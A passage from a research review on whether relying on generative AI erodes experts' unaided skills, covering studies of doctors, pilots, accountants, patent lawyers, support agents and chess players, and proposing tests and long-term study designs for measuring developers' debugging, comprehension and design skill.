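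Pedersen and colleagues also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without AI did not decline after the AI was introduced, and doctors with high detection rates improved faster. But the doctors' three years of extra experience could hide a loss of skill, and neither this study nor the Norwegian trial compared its doctors with similar colleagues who never had AI.

### Pilots and accountants after years of automation

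Airline pilots have relied on automation for much longer than software developers have relied on generative AI. Casner and colleagues (2014) put 16 pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator, varied how much of the automation they could use, and graded how they flew. Most pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even when they said they rarely practised. They had more frequent and more serious problems with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, deciding the next navigational step, and recognising that an instrument had failed.

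The researchers also asked the pilots what they were thinking about as they flew. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on the thinking tasks. Casner and colleagues concluded that pilots may keep these skills if they stay engaged in supervising the automation.

The study tested 16 pilots once, with no record of their earlier performance and no comparison group of similar pilots who flew without automation. It shows that the pilots did worse on the thinking tasks than on hand flying, but not how much of either skill they had lost. Navigating without a map display may always have been the harder task. But the pattern matches the finding from skill-decay research that mental skills fade faster than physical ones. Airlines also test their pilots regularly in simulators, which gives them some scheduled practice in hand flying.

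Skill loss has also been reported among accountants, whose work involves even less physical skill. Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues studied accountants who had used an automated accounting system, without AI, for more than a decade. When they lost access to the system, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks, Rinta-Kahila told Scientific American. This is one of the few cases in which people relied on a tool for long enough to lose skill from disuse alone. Over ten years, though, an accounting department also hires new people, some of whom may never have done those tasks by hand.

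### Patent lawyers who reviewed better after three months with AI

Drafting a patent is much like programming. The text has to be exact, and a single careless word such as "must" or "essential" can needlessly narrow what the patent protects. The field experiment with patent lawyers mentioned earlier is the only study here that randomly assigned experts to use generative AI for months and then tested them without it.

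Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?*, recruited 133 lawyers from 11 US firms. Park (2026), in *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과*, a detailed Korean summary of the paper, reports that 90 received an AI writing assistant and 43 did not. The assistant could rewrite passages, insert new text, give feedback from an editor's or expert's point of view, and check the document for inconsistencies.

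The lawyers drafted part of a patent for a made-up invention about ten days into the trial and again after about three months. Lawyers in the AI group could use the assistant for both drafts. At the end, everyone also did a "redlining" task without AI, in which they marked corrections on a fictional patent draft and commented on its strengths and weaknesses. The researchers had generated this draft with AI, and it contained many errors. Two attorneys, picked at random from six at a separate firm, scored each piece of work without knowing who had used AI.

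With the assistant, the lawyers' drafts were better by 0.34 standard deviations in the first round and 0.38 in the second, with larger gains for juniors (lawyers with less than seven years' experience). On the redlining task without AI, the lawyers who had used the assistant still scored 0.32 standard deviations higher than the others, according to The Signal's *Human Advancement* (2026). But the advantage was concentrated among seniors, who scored 0.45 higher, which puts the typical senior who had used AI above roughly two-thirds of the seniors who had not. Juniors showed no average gain, and Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?* reports that their scores split, with more strong ones and more weak ones.

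David Autor, the MIT economist who led the study, told Lichtenberg (2026), in *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’*, that AI evens out performance but widens gaps in skill, because only lawyers who already had the right "foundational mental models" could learn from it. The result is encouraging for experts, but it is less firm than the headline figures make it seem, because only 91 lawyers completed the final test and each comparison included far fewer.

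| Group in the unaided test | Had used AI | Had not used AI | Difference (standard deviations) | Rough margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior lawyers | 45 | 22 | +0.45 | ±0.5 |
| Junior lawyers | 17 | 7 | About 0 | ±0.9 |

The margins come from a simple calculation based on group sizes, and a more careful analysis could narrow them. For seniors, the true benefit could plausibly be anywhere from nothing to a full standard deviation. For juniors, the result is so uncertain that the true effect could be a substantial gain or a substantial loss. With only seven people in the comparison group, it is also hard to say that the juniors' scores "split". The scoring also added noise, since two attorneys' scores for the same work correlated at only 0.47 to 0.59.

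The original plan for the trial would have produced stronger evidence. Its registry entry, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers* (Autor, 2025), described up to 350 participants, with tasks that involved critiquing and correcting drafts in both rounds. In practice, the lawyers did the redlining task only at the end. Without an early unaided score to show how much each lawyer changed, the comparison relies on random assignment having made small groups alike. About a third of each group dropped out before the final test, so the dropout rates give no sign that the AI drove people away.

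Google supplied the assistant, paid the study's direct costs and employed all six of Autor's co-authors, and the participating firms draft patents for Google. The company had reason to welcome evidence that AI builds expertise. The finding about juniors is less favorable to AI, which makes simple bias a less likely explanation. Nordqvist (2026) points out in *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience* that the trial tested one custom tool and that three months is too short to establish what happens over a career.

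A more basic limitation is that the unaided task tested only reviewing. The assistant took over some of the drafting, so drafting was the skill most likely to fade, but the researchers never tested it without AI. The AI group may even have had more practice at reviewing, because they had spent three months reading and correcting AI-written text, which is also what the redlining task required. They could have become better at spotting AI's mistakes but a little slower at writing a claim from scratch. According to Park, the redlining task also resembles the work seniors usually do, while juniors spend more of their time drafting. Seniors may have kept up their main skill because they still did that work themselves.

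### Call-centre agents and chess players

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a company that introduced an AI assistant, which suggested replies during chats with customers. Agents could send, edit or ignore each suggestion. With the assistant, they resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. Newer and less skilled agents gained the most, while the most experienced and skilled became slightly faster, with a small drop in quality.

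Yao notes that during outages, when agents had to work without the AI assistant, those who had used it still handled chats faster than they had before getting it. They had apparently learned something from its suggestions, such as which question to ask first. This is a gain in unaided performance, but speed is a narrow measure. An agent can reuse remembered phrases during a short outage without being able to handle a difficult complaint alone. And since the assistant mostly helped weaker agents, the result probably has more to do with novices learning than with experts keeping their skills. It is weak evidence about senior developers, who have less to learn from an AI's typical answer.

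Chess is a clearer example of people getting better by using a machine. Yao cites a study by Gaessler and Piezunka (2023), in which training with chess computers raised players' Elo ratings by roughly 11 points a year. An Elo rating predicts how a player will do against an opponent:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

Here D is the player's rating minus the opponent's. A win counts as 1 and a draw as 0.5. Two players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 0.50. A lead of 11 points raises the expected score to 0.516, a difference the player would hardly notice. If the lead grew by 11 points a year, after five years it would be 55 points and the expected score would be 0.58, enough to matter in a tournament.

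The study found that the gains went mostly to lower-rated players, while ratings at world-champion level neither rose nor fell. Chess computers replaced a human opponent, and the player still had to choose every move. Tournaments also ban computers, so anyone who had stopped thinking for themselves would soon have started losing. Developers face no comparable check, because their employers let them use AI on the tasks that count.

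### Did the tool replace the expert's effort or support it?

Yao distinguishes between people who let AI do the work ("substitute" mode) and people who take its help but keep making the effort ("complement" mode). This distinction explains several of the cases well. Chess players improved with computers that supported their own effort. The accountants forgot how to do the work after the accounting system took it over, and pilots had trouble navigating after autopilots and map displays took over navigation.

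Colonoscopy is harder to classify. The AI seems to support the doctor, since it only marks suspicious spots and the doctor still moves the camera, examines the bowel and decides what to remove. Yet the Polish doctors appeared to get worse. The AI may have taken over a small but crucial step, noticing the suspicious spots. Doctors keep practising that step if they search before checking the AI's marks, but not if they wait for the marks. To predict who will lose skill, researchers therefore need to know which step the expert stopped doing, not just how the tool as a whole is classified.

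The table applies this question to each case.

| Case | What the tool took over | What the expert still did | What researchers tested without the tool | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopy, Poland | Some of the noticing | Handled the camera, judged and removed polyps | Finding adenomas, on days without AI | Fell from 28.4% to 22.4% |
| Colonoscopy, Norway | Possibly very little, among experienced doctors | The same | Finding polyps of 5 mm or more, after AI ended | No clear change |
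| Airline pilots | Flying and navigation, for long stretches | Supervised, sometimes flew by hand | Flying and navigating in a simulator | Hand flying mostly intact, thinking tasks weaker |
| Accountants | Routine accounting tasks, for over ten years | Other accounting work | Those same routine tasks | Several forgotten |
| Patent lawyers | Part of the drafting | Judged and corrected the text | Correcting a faulty draft | Seniors ahead of seniors without AI, juniors no better on average |
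| Call-centre agents | Part of the wording and problem solving | Chose what to send | Speed during outages | Faster than before AI |
| Chess players | The opponent's role | Chose every move | Tournament results | Better, except at the very top |

These cases differ in more than the tool's role. The accountants relied on automation for over ten years and the lawyers for only three months, so the lawyers could still lose skill later. The researchers also measured different things, from speed to the number of polyps found. The comparison therefore can't prove that replacing effort causes the loss. An experiment that gave similar people two versions of a tool would provide stronger evidence. According to Yao, the high-school mathematics experiment mentioned earlier did this. Students who had practised with a standard ChatGPT interface got 17% lower grades on exams without AI, while those whose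 AI tutor gave hints avoided that loss. But these students were novices, and none of the studies of experts compared tools this way.

### How far the cases carry over to programming

The pilots are probably the best comparison for a developer who supervises coding agents. Writing syntax is like hand flying, in that it is fairly automatic after thousands of hours of practice. Keeping track of what a large program is doing, choosing the next step and noticing a wrong signal are more like the tasks that gave the pilots trouble. If the comparison holds, Ben might still write a neat function by hand but struggle to work out which part of the refund service was giving him wrong information about a payment. The link with wandering minds also suggests that how a developer supervises matters as much as how much they delegate. The comparison has limits, since supervising an agent calls for more judgement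 than watching a steady flight. But a developer who lets several agents run and returns only to approve the results may be just as disengaged as a bored pilot.

Colonoscopy is more relevant to code review. When a tool marks suspicious lines in a proposed change, the reviewer still reads the code but may start to look only where the marks are. The reviewer might then miss more faults when the tool is off, and this could happen within months, long before any skill faded from disuse. The comparison is limited because a doctor has one pass through the bowel and a few minutes to spot a growth, whereas a developer can reread the code, run it and add tests. The Norwegian result suggests that developers might also recover after working without the tool for a while.

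The lawyers' trial tested a skill that senior developers also need, since reviewing a flawed AI draft is similar to reviewing a flawed AI pull request. It supports the idea that experienced developers who use AI actively could become better reviewers. It is much weaker evidence that they will keep their ability to find a bug or design a system without help, because the trial did not test the equivalent skill in lawyers. The lawyers also used the assistant as a writing aid, passage by passage, which is closer to using a coding assistant than an agent that delivers a finished feature. A senior developer who delegates a whole feature works less closely with the code, and working closely with the text may have helped the senior lawyers.

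Developers could practise against AI as chess players do against computers, though few seem to do so at work. An AI could plant a fault in a copy of the refund service for Ana to find, or attack a design she had written and make her defend it, so that she does the difficult part herself. But this takes time that an employer could use for shipping features, and the chess study gives no reason to expect much further improvement in someone already near the top. Such practice might still help Ana keep the skill she has, but nobody has tested that with developers.

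## How can a developer's unaided skill be tested, and tested again?

To find out whether Ana has kept her skill, researchers have to measure what she can do without AI, then measure it again years later on the same scale. Companies have a lot of data about their developers, but most of it describes work done with AI.

### Why output, speed and self-assessment mislead

Output is the easiest thing to count, usually as lines of code, pull requests or commits (sets of changes saved to a program's history). When developers use AI agents to write code, these counts include the agents' work. Claude Code adds a line naming Claude as co-author to every commit it produces, and *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) counted 7.8 million such commits from about 185,500 people in 13 months. Researchers could exclude those commits, but code copied from a chatbot carries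 no label.

Output counts can also give inconsistent results. In April 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT for most of the month, and several researchers used records from GitHub, where developers store and share code, to measure the effect on Italian developers. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) found that output fell by around 50% for two business days and then recovered. Their revised analysis of over 36,000 users, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), found no systematic effect on experienced developers' overall output and a small drop in routine work such as debugging. *Beyond Code* (2025) estimated an 8.7% fall in the first week. These estimates come from different samples and measures, and Italians could still use GitHub Copilot throughout. Even so, if such records can't show whether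 output halved or barely changed, they are unlikely to reveal a slow change in skill.

Speed with AI depends on the tool as well as the developer, so Ben may get faster every year because agents improve. In the logic-puzzle experiment described earlier, Wu and colleagues tried to predict people's final unaided scores from how well they had done while AI was available. The predictions were too high for people who had used the AI and slightly too low for those who had not. Burelli, Calefato and colleagues (2026), in *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception*, describe a starker result from a study by Sankaranarayanan. People with unrestricted AI built software as productively as people whose AI use came with structured support, but the unrestricted group failed 77% of later maintenance tasks without AI, compared with 39% for the supported group.

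Developers' own judgement is no better a guide. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial mentioned earlier, by researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen developers, who had contributed to their open-source projects for five years on average, completed 246 real tasks from those projects. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. It made tasks take 19% longer, yet afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. They wrote 47% more code with AI, relative to the expected length of the task, so counting lines of code would also have wrongly suggested that AI made them faster.

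The trial was small and used tools from early 2025, so the slowdown is weak evidence about today's agents. The gap in perception is more relevant to deskilling, because these developers were reasonable judges of their work in general. Their forecasts of how long each task would take correlated at about 0.6 with the actual times. They could tell roughly which tasks were long, but not how long the same task would have taken under the other condition. A developer who says that AI has weakened their debugging is making the same kind of comparison, between their current skill and the skill they would have had without AI.

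Developers' ratings of their current skill are also weak indicators of it. *Relations between effort estimates, skill indicators, and measured programming skill* (Jørgensen, Bergersen and Liestøl, 2019) reports on a programming test given to 104 professionals at companies in Poland and Ukraine. The developers' ratings of their own skill correlated with their scores at only 0.27 to 0.29. The companies' grades of junior, intermediate and senior correlated even less, at 0.14, and 26% of the seniors scored in the bottom quarter. Neither managers nor developers could judge skill reliably, so they would probably struggle to notice a gradual decline.

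### A test built for professionals

The test those 104 developers took grew out of work by Bergersen, Sjøberg and Dybå (2014), in *Construction and Validation of an Instrument for Measuring Programming Skill*. They had 65 professional developers from eight countries solve 19 Java tasks over two days, and scored each solution on its quality and the time it took. Developers could earn partial credit, and each higher score required meeting all the requirements for the lower ones.

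To turn these results into a measure of skill, the researchers used the Rasch model, which also underlies the PISA tests of schoolchildren. In its simplest form, which scores each task as solved or not, the model is:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−(ability − difficulty)))

The model places developers' ability and tasks' difficulty on the same scale, measured in logits. A developer's chance of solving a task depends only on the gap between the two, and is 50% when they are equal.

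Jørgensen and colleagues set zero as the average difficulty of their tasks. On that scale, the median developer had an ability of −0.12, and a developer at the 75th percentile had 0.62. Suppose Ana's ability falls from 0.6 to −0.1, or from about the 75th percentile to about the median. Her chance of solving a task of average difficulty drops from 65% to 48%, and her chance of solving a harder task, of difficulty 1, drops from 40% to 25%.

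This makes the model useful for a study that lasts years. If Ana solves half of a set of easy tasks in 2027 and half of a set of hard ones in 2029, her raw score is the same but her ability has risen. Researchers can use the model to detect this rise if they already know how difficult each task is.

The test is limited as a way to study deskilling. Jørgensen and colleagues used five tasks, including adding a feature to a cash-machine program and writing tests for a program that listed files. Only one involved fixing a bug, and none tested architecture. The model is also based on the assumption that a single ability explains all the results. If AI made Ana worse at debugging but better at reading code, a single score might not change, so each skill needs its own scale. Two of the three researchers on the 104-developer study, including Bergersen, have a financial interest in the company that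 owns the test, which is a reason for independent researchers to check how well it works.

### A task for each skill

To test debugging, researchers can plant faults in unfamiliar programs, with each cause some distance in the code from its symptom. In a small payments program, for instance, customers might receive two refunds because another part of the code resends any request that takes longer than ten seconds. The faults should resemble real ones. *AI-Generated Code Issues* (2026) is a promising source because it classifies problems that developers attributed to AI code in project histories, shared ChatGPT conversations and interviews.

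The scoring should separate finding a cause from repairing it, because finding causes is the part AI seems to have taken over. A participant could earn one point for narrowing the fault to the right part of the program, two for also explaining the cause, and three if their repair then passes hidden tests without breaking anything else. A developer who can no longer find a fault, but can still repair it once someone points to it, would lose points at the lower steps. Researchers should separately record cases where a participant gets the program working by trial and error but can't explain the cause, because these don't fit the scale.

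Researchers could test comprehension with the tasks proposed earlier, in which participants predict an unfamiliar program's output or name the parts that a change would affect. A developer might pass these by tracing each line without seeing what the code is for. Asking participants to explain a function's purpose in a few sentences tests that understanding better, but people have to mark the answers. The questions also have to be hard enough. In the experiment by White and colleagues, about half of the attempts at short Java programs earned full marks, which hid any difference between people with and without AI.

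Architecture is the hardest skill to score because several designs can be good. Each participant might receive a page of requirements for a refund service, spend 45 minutes on a design, and then answer a reviewer's standard questions, such as what happens if the bank is offline for an hour, or which part would have to change if refunds had to work in a second currency. Experienced architects would rate the written design and the answers against fixed criteria, such as whether the design could lose a payment.

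Judges often disagree about work like this. In the patent-lawyer trial, two attorneys' scores for the same draft correlated at only 0.47 to 0.59. Averaging over more judges helps. If two judges correlate at 0.5, a standard formula gives the reliability of an average over k judges:

reliability = 0.5k / (1 + 0.5(k − 1))

Average scores from two judges would have a reliability of 0.67, and scores from four would reach 0.80, so researchers would need about four experienced architects to judge each design. Judges may also become stricter over the years, or come to expect newer technology. Researchers should keep the designs from every round of measurement and have the judges score them together at the end, in random order and without dates. Judges will still be able to date some designs by the tools they mention.

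A last task would test whether developers can find errors in AI-written code, which is now much of their job. Kreitmeir and Raschky cite a study by Kabir and colleagues in which 52% of ChatGPT's answers to 517 programming questions contained errors, and users overlooked those errors 39% of the time. Participants here would review 20 changes written by an agent, 10 of them faulty, and mark the ones they would reject.

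The test needs the 10 sound changes because a developer could catch many faults just by rejecting most changes. Suppose Ana and Ben each reject eight of the faulty changes, but Ana also rejects two sound changes and Ben rejects six. Ben is barely telling good code from bad. Subtracting the share of sound changes rejected from the share of faulty ones rejected gives 0.6 for Ana and 0.2 for Ben. People will probably look harder in a test, where they expect faults, than on a busy afternoon at work, so the score measures what they can catch rather than what they usually catch.

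Developers who supervise agents get a lot of practice reviewing AI code. They could improve at it while losing the ability to find a fault that nobody has pointed out. Similarly, the lawyers may have become better at correcting AI drafts, but nobody knows whether they could still write as well. A study that tested only review of AI code could therefore conclude that AI builds skill when it had eroded debugging.

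### Using the test more than once

People do better on a test the second time even if their skill hasn't changed. They may remember the answers or know what kind of problem to expect. Among Wu and colleagues' participants who never asked for AI help, the number of objects placed correctly per minute rose by 90% within about an hour. The task was an unfamiliar puzzle with hidden patterns to discover, so an experienced developer debugging code in a familiar language should gain much less. But even a modest gain could hide a loss. If taking the test once raises later scores by 0.2 standard deviations and AI lowers them by 0.2, researchers will see no change.

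To avoid testing whether developers remember earlier tasks, researchers need equivalent forms, or versions of the test with different tasks but the same difficulty. They could give a large pool of tasks to a separate group of developers, use the Rasch model to estimate how hard each task is, and sort the tasks into forms. Participants would take the forms in different orders so that a slightly easier form would not be mistaken for an improvement in skill. A practice session with unscored tasks before the first wave would prevent much of the later gain that comes from getting used to the test.

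Tasks also go out of date. A fault in a library that was widely used in 2026 may baffle developers in 2030 who have never used it. Researchers can replace some tasks and keep others to link the old and new versions of the test. Jørgensen and colleagues did something similar when they used three tasks whose difficulty earlier research had established to calibrate two new ones.

Recalibration can hide a loss of skill, however, because the Rasch model uses only the gap between ability and difficulty and so can't distinguish developers getting worse from tasks getting harder. Suppose every developer loses 0.5 logits of debugging skill by 2030, and researchers then use a fresh group of developers to estimate the difficulty of the old tasks. The tasks will appear 0.5 logits harder and the developers exactly as able as before. Codeforces ratings have a similar problem, since they would not fall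 if everyone lost the same amount of skill. Researchers should therefore keep the difficulties they estimated at the start. An outdated task could then look like lost skill, so the linking tasks should depend as little as possible on particular products. For example, a fault in the logic of a refund calculation will stay relevant longer than one in a payment library.

The test must also be long enough to give a person roughly the same score twice. The retest correlation, r, measures how closely people's scores in one wave track their scores in the next. In the Rasch model, each solved-or-unsolved task tells researchers most about a person when the chance of success is 50%, and n such tasks leave an error variance of 4/n. If developers' true abilities have a variance of 1 and nobody's skill changes, the best possible retest correlation is:

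r = 1 / (1 + 4/n)

Five tasks give a reliability of 0.56 and twenty give 0.83, assuming the tasks' difficulty matches each developer's ability. Partial credit would help a little, but real tasks will rarely match that closely. In Jørgensen and colleagues' test, 96% of developers solved one task and 15% solved another, so those two tasks provided little information about most of them.

Even a twenty-task test can't reliably show whether one developer's skill has declined. Ana's fall of 0.7 logits would be only slightly larger than the typical error in the difference between two such tests, about 0.63. Researchers can still detect a fall in the average of many developers, but a company would be unwise to use the scores to conclude that Ben's skill had declined.

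Testing a single skill with twenty 15-minute tasks would take five hours. *Exploring the value of student self evaluation in introductory programming* describes long tests of programming knowledge as stressful and "poorly suited for repeated assessment" within a single course. A yearly test is easier to justify, but few companies would release their senior developers for several days a year. A practical study might test debugging and comprehension thoroughly, because those tasks can be short, and accept a rougher measure of design.

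### Keeping AI out and effort up

Instructions alone don't ensure that developers take a test without AI. In Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, many participants used AI despite a ban. Becker and colleagues found three breaches in 54 screen recordings, although they were paying the developers $150 an hour and had explained the rules. *How Do Developers Interact with AI?* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers excluded a participant after watching the recordings. People also break the rule by accident. In *ChatGPT* (2026), a study of how people understand and change unfamiliar code, one participant who was supposed to work without AI twice opened an AI summary in search results.

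The safest way to test unaided skill is in supervised sessions on a machine that the researchers provide. The machine could hold the official documentation for the relevant language and a standard debugger, with no internet connection. Search results now contain so much AI text that allowing web search would make the test a less clear measure of unaided skill, although excluding it is slightly artificial, since developers searched the web long before chatbots existed. The documentation must stay the same in every wave, because better documentation would also raise scores. Remote tests are cheaper, and the 104 professionals took theirs through a browser, but researchers can't tell through a browser whether there is a phone on the desk.

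Participants also have to be willing to work without AI and to try hard when they do. In a later experiment, METR (2026) found that some developers now avoid AI-free work even when researchers pay them for it. Those who take part may put less effort into tasks they would normally give to an agent, and heavy AI users may lose interest soonest. Participants' scores would then fall even if their skills had not.

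To measure effort, researchers could count skipped tasks, as Liu and colleagues did, and record how long people worked before giving up. They should also pay for correct answers, which Liu and colleagues did not. If heavy AI users do as well as others when they are paid for correct fixes but give up sooner when they aren't, they have probably kept their skill and lost some persistence. An employer might care about lost persistence almost as much as lost skill, but the remedy would be different.

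Results should stay confidential. A developer who thinks their manager will see a bad score may refuse to take part or practise for a week beforehand. Riva and colleagues recommend that organisations measure unaided competence to monitor the organisation, not to screen individuals.

### Lost skill, rustiness and the jolt of withdrawal

Suppose the test works, and Ben scores 70 on debugging before he starts using AI and 56 three years later. He may have suffered a lasting loss of skill. He may be rusty and need some practice to get the skill back. Or the sudden loss of a tool he uses all day may have lowered his score, because he had to remember where the documentation is, set up the debugger himself and tolerate working slowly.

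That last reaction can appear long before any skill could decay. Liu and colleagues' participants did worse after only 10 to 15 minutes with AI. When the researchers repeated the fractions experiment, they gave the comparison group a sidebar of worked solutions and then removed it, so that both groups had to adjust to a changed screen. The gap shrank, but the researchers had also improved the experiment in other ways. Riva and colleagues also caution that a drop straight after withdrawal may reflect motivation or adjustment.

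Outages and bans can't separate the three explanations either. *AIDA* (2026), a registry of AI outages, shows that developers of automated cryptocurrency-trading programs released less new code while AI services were down, although their existing programs kept trading. These developers evidently rely on AI, but someone who expects the service to return within hours may just wait, as Ben did with the double refunds. A pause therefore doesn't show that they couldn't write the code.

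A better test would measure the same person several times over two to three weeks. The participant would first attempt a scored task with no preparation, which shows how they would cope in an outage. They would then spend half a day on unscored work without AI, using similar tools but different programs, and take a second version of the scored task. After ten hours of unaided practice over two weeks, they would take a third. The table gives invented scores for three people who did equally well before AI and about equally badly on the first task, and for a colleague who never stopped working by hand.

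| What happened to the developer | Before AI | First task without AI | After half a day's warm-up | After ten hours' practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept working by hand | 70 | 70 | 71 | 73 |
| Jolt of losing the tool | 70 | 57 | 70 | 73 |
| Rustiness | 70 | 56 | 62 | 72 |
| Lasting loss | 70 | 56 | 59 | 63 |

Judging by the first task alone, all three AI users would seem to have lost the same amount of skill. The warm-up shows which one only needed to adjust, and the other two differ in how quickly they relearn. The colleague who worked by hand is needed for comparison because everybody improves a little with practice on the test. An AI user who climbs back to 70 after ten hours would still be three points behind that colleague.

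Nobody knows how long the initial disruption lasts when a developer who has used agents for years works without them, so half a day is a guess that a pilot study should check. There is also no natural line between rustiness and lasting loss, since even a badly eroded skill might return with enough practice. Researchers should decide in advance how many hours count as quick recovery. Employers may prefer a different limit, because a company can plan for an engineer who needs a day to get back into debugging but not for one who needs six months.

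Slow relearning doesn't by itself prove that a developer once had the skill, because someone who never learned to debug without AI would also improve slowly. Only a score from before they relied on AI can rule this out. The practice phase, with its ten hours of debugging by hand, may also restore some of the skill that researchers want to follow. They could save it for the last wave, or give it earlier to a small, randomly chosen group and analyse that group's later scores separately.

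## Which long-term study designs could attribute a decline to AI?

A good test can show that a developer's unaided skill has fallen, but not why. *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026), a field study, reports that there is not yet direct evidence that AI use makes developers lose skills. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) calls for longitudinal studies, which test the same people at least twice, to find out what happens after experienced developers adopt these tools. Whether such studies can attribute a decline to AI depends mostly on whom they compare those developers with.

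### Following one group of developers

The simplest design has no comparison group. Researchers recruit 300 experienced developers in 2027, test them without AI, and test them again in 2030. Suppose the average debugging score falls from 70 to 64.

AI could explain all of the six-point drop or none of it. Everyone is three years older, and people tend to slow down with age, which matters in a timed test. Some developers have been promoted and now have little time for debugging. Others have moved from payment systems to mobile apps, so the test no longer resembles their work. The average would also fall if the best developers dropped out of the study, even if no one got worse.

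Researchers could compare heavy and light AI users within the group, but developers choose how much to delegate. A promotion could leave a developer with less time to code, causing both heavier delegation to agents and a decline in skill. Or a developer whose debugging is already slipping may turn to agents for that reason. Recording everyone's AI use several times a year would help with the second problem by showing whether heavier use came before the decline, but it would not help with the first. The contest records that Yao studied have the same weakness.

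Developers who join a study in 2027 will already have used AI for years, so the study would miss any skill they lost before the first test. But because most experienced developers' skills have levelled off, steady scores over three years, after allowing for gains from retaking the test, would make a large recent loss unlikely.

### Randomly assigning developers to AI or none

Random assignment removes most of these alternative explanations. Researchers test every developer, randomly choose who may use AI at work, and test everyone again each year. Ageing, promotions and new projects should affect both groups about equally, so a gap too large to be chance would come from the AI. Assigning whole teams would be better than assigning individuals, because a developer without AI whose teammates all use agents would spend much of the day reviewing agent-written code.

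Firms have run experiments of this kind with programmers. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, by Cui, Demirer and colleagues, reports three field experiments in which an AI coding assistant raised the number of tasks completed, with the largest gains among less experienced developers, according to Yao. But those experiments measured output while developers had the tool, and they date from 2024 or earlier, when working without AI was still normal.

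Few developers would now agree to a long-term trial that randomly assigned some of them to work without AI. In an experiment that METR began in August 2025, 57 developers with a median of ten years' experience submitted more than 800 tasks, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said that doing too much the old way was "like trying to get across the city walking" after getting used to Uber. Another finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI.

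METR's method could not have measured deskilling, because a developer who uses AI for half of their tasks has only one set of skills to test. Researchers would have to assign whole people, or whole teams, to work with or without AI for the entire study. METR has considered assigning people and expects that even more developers would refuse to take part. Those who accepted would mostly be the ones who rely on AI least, so the trial would reveal little about developers who delegate heavily to AI. Higher pay would help, and METR suggests short, intensive experiments at higher rates, but skills take years to fade. Even at METR's later rate of $50 an hour, a full working year without AI would cost about $96,000 per developer.

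The patent-lawyer trial kept a comparison group for three months. According to Autor's registration, the AI group was to be twice as large, partly to make recruitment easier.

Some people will use AI secretly. Researchers should still compare the groups as the lottery formed them, because developers who obey the rules may differ from those who don't. If a third of the no-AI group uses agents as much as everyone else, a true effect of −6 points will show up as −4. Researchers can correct for this by dividing by the difference between the two groups' shares of users:

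effect of AI = −4 ÷ (1 − 1/3) = −6

The correction works only if the assignment affects scores solely through AI use. A developer who resents losing the lottery and stops trying would violate that condition.

### Protecting some practice without AI

Researchers can far more easily ask developers to give up AI for four hours a week than for three years, so in this design everyone keeps their agents. A randomly chosen half spends four hours a week fixing real bugs without AI. The other half spends the same amount of time on training that allows AI, so that both groups get equal time away from deadlines. Researchers test everyone at the start and once a year after that.

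This would show whether regular practice preserves skill, not whether AI erodes it. Four hours a week of careful debugging might have improved developers' scores even before these tools existed. A benefit would therefore make lost practice a more credible cause of decline, but it wouldn't measure how much skill developers had lost because of AI.

A small benefit would also be hard to interpret because the weekly afternoon might prevent only part of the skill loss. In the pessimistic version of the earlier practice model, a developer who keeps 30% of their old practice has a skill level of 0.73 after two years. If the weekly afternoon raises the practice they keep to 50%, the level is 0.81. The trial would measure a gap of 0.08, although the developer without the afternoons had lost 0.27. Finding no benefit could mean that experts' skills hold up anyway, or that four hours was too little.

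Researchers could learn more by also randomising which skill developers practise, with some debugging by hand and the rest working out designs by hand. If each group did better only in the skill it had practised, better morale or more familiarity with working alone would be a poor explanation, because either should raise scores in both skills. Of the designs that rely on random assignment, companies are most likely to accept this one, and its cost is small enough to sustain for years.

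### Taking AI away from regular users

Researchers can also study volunteers who already depend on AI by taking it away for a while. They test a group of habitual users, then randomly assign some to work without AI for three months while the rest carry on as before. They test everyone again, return the tools, and test once more some months later. Drug trials use the same method to find out whether patients on a long-term medicine still need it.

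If AI use had been holding skill down, developers who stop using it should pull ahead of those who continue, then lose that advantage after the tools return. Anyone might improve after three months of extra practice, but a decline after the tools return would tie the change more closely to AI use.

Four days without AI is too short to test for lost skill, because participants can postpone their work until the study ends. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports on frequent chatbot users who stopped for four consecutive working days and kept a diary. The ten people analysed, all in South Korea, were mostly students, with one junior developer. Some postponed work, some accepted lower quality, and they misjudged how long tasks would take. The developer described being unable to "even catch a bug", and blamed a habit of copying code back and forth without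 understanding it. Oh and colleagues think the disruption shows that people had reorganised their work around the tools, and argue against treating it as lost skill. A longer withdrawal would make it harder to put work off, but it may also attract the people who need AI least. One student said they would not have joined even the four-day study if they had had a coding assignment that week, and a three-month withdrawal may have the same problem.

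Withdrawing AI also can't reveal a loss that practice repairs slowly or not at all. If Ben needed two years to recover his debugging skill, three months without an agent might improve it too little to notice, and researchers might conclude that AI had done him no harm. Comparing the volunteers with developers who never relied on AI would reveal the loss, but researchers struggle to find such developers.

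### Rolling AI out team by team

A company that has not yet introduced agents could do so in stages, with the order of teams chosen at random. With 24 teams, for example, researchers could test every developer every six months and give agents to six more teams immediately after each of the first four tests. Every team would then have agents by the fifth test, two years after the start. Statisticians call this a stepped-wedge trial. Companies like it because nobody permanently misses out, and they rarely have the capacity to train every team at once.

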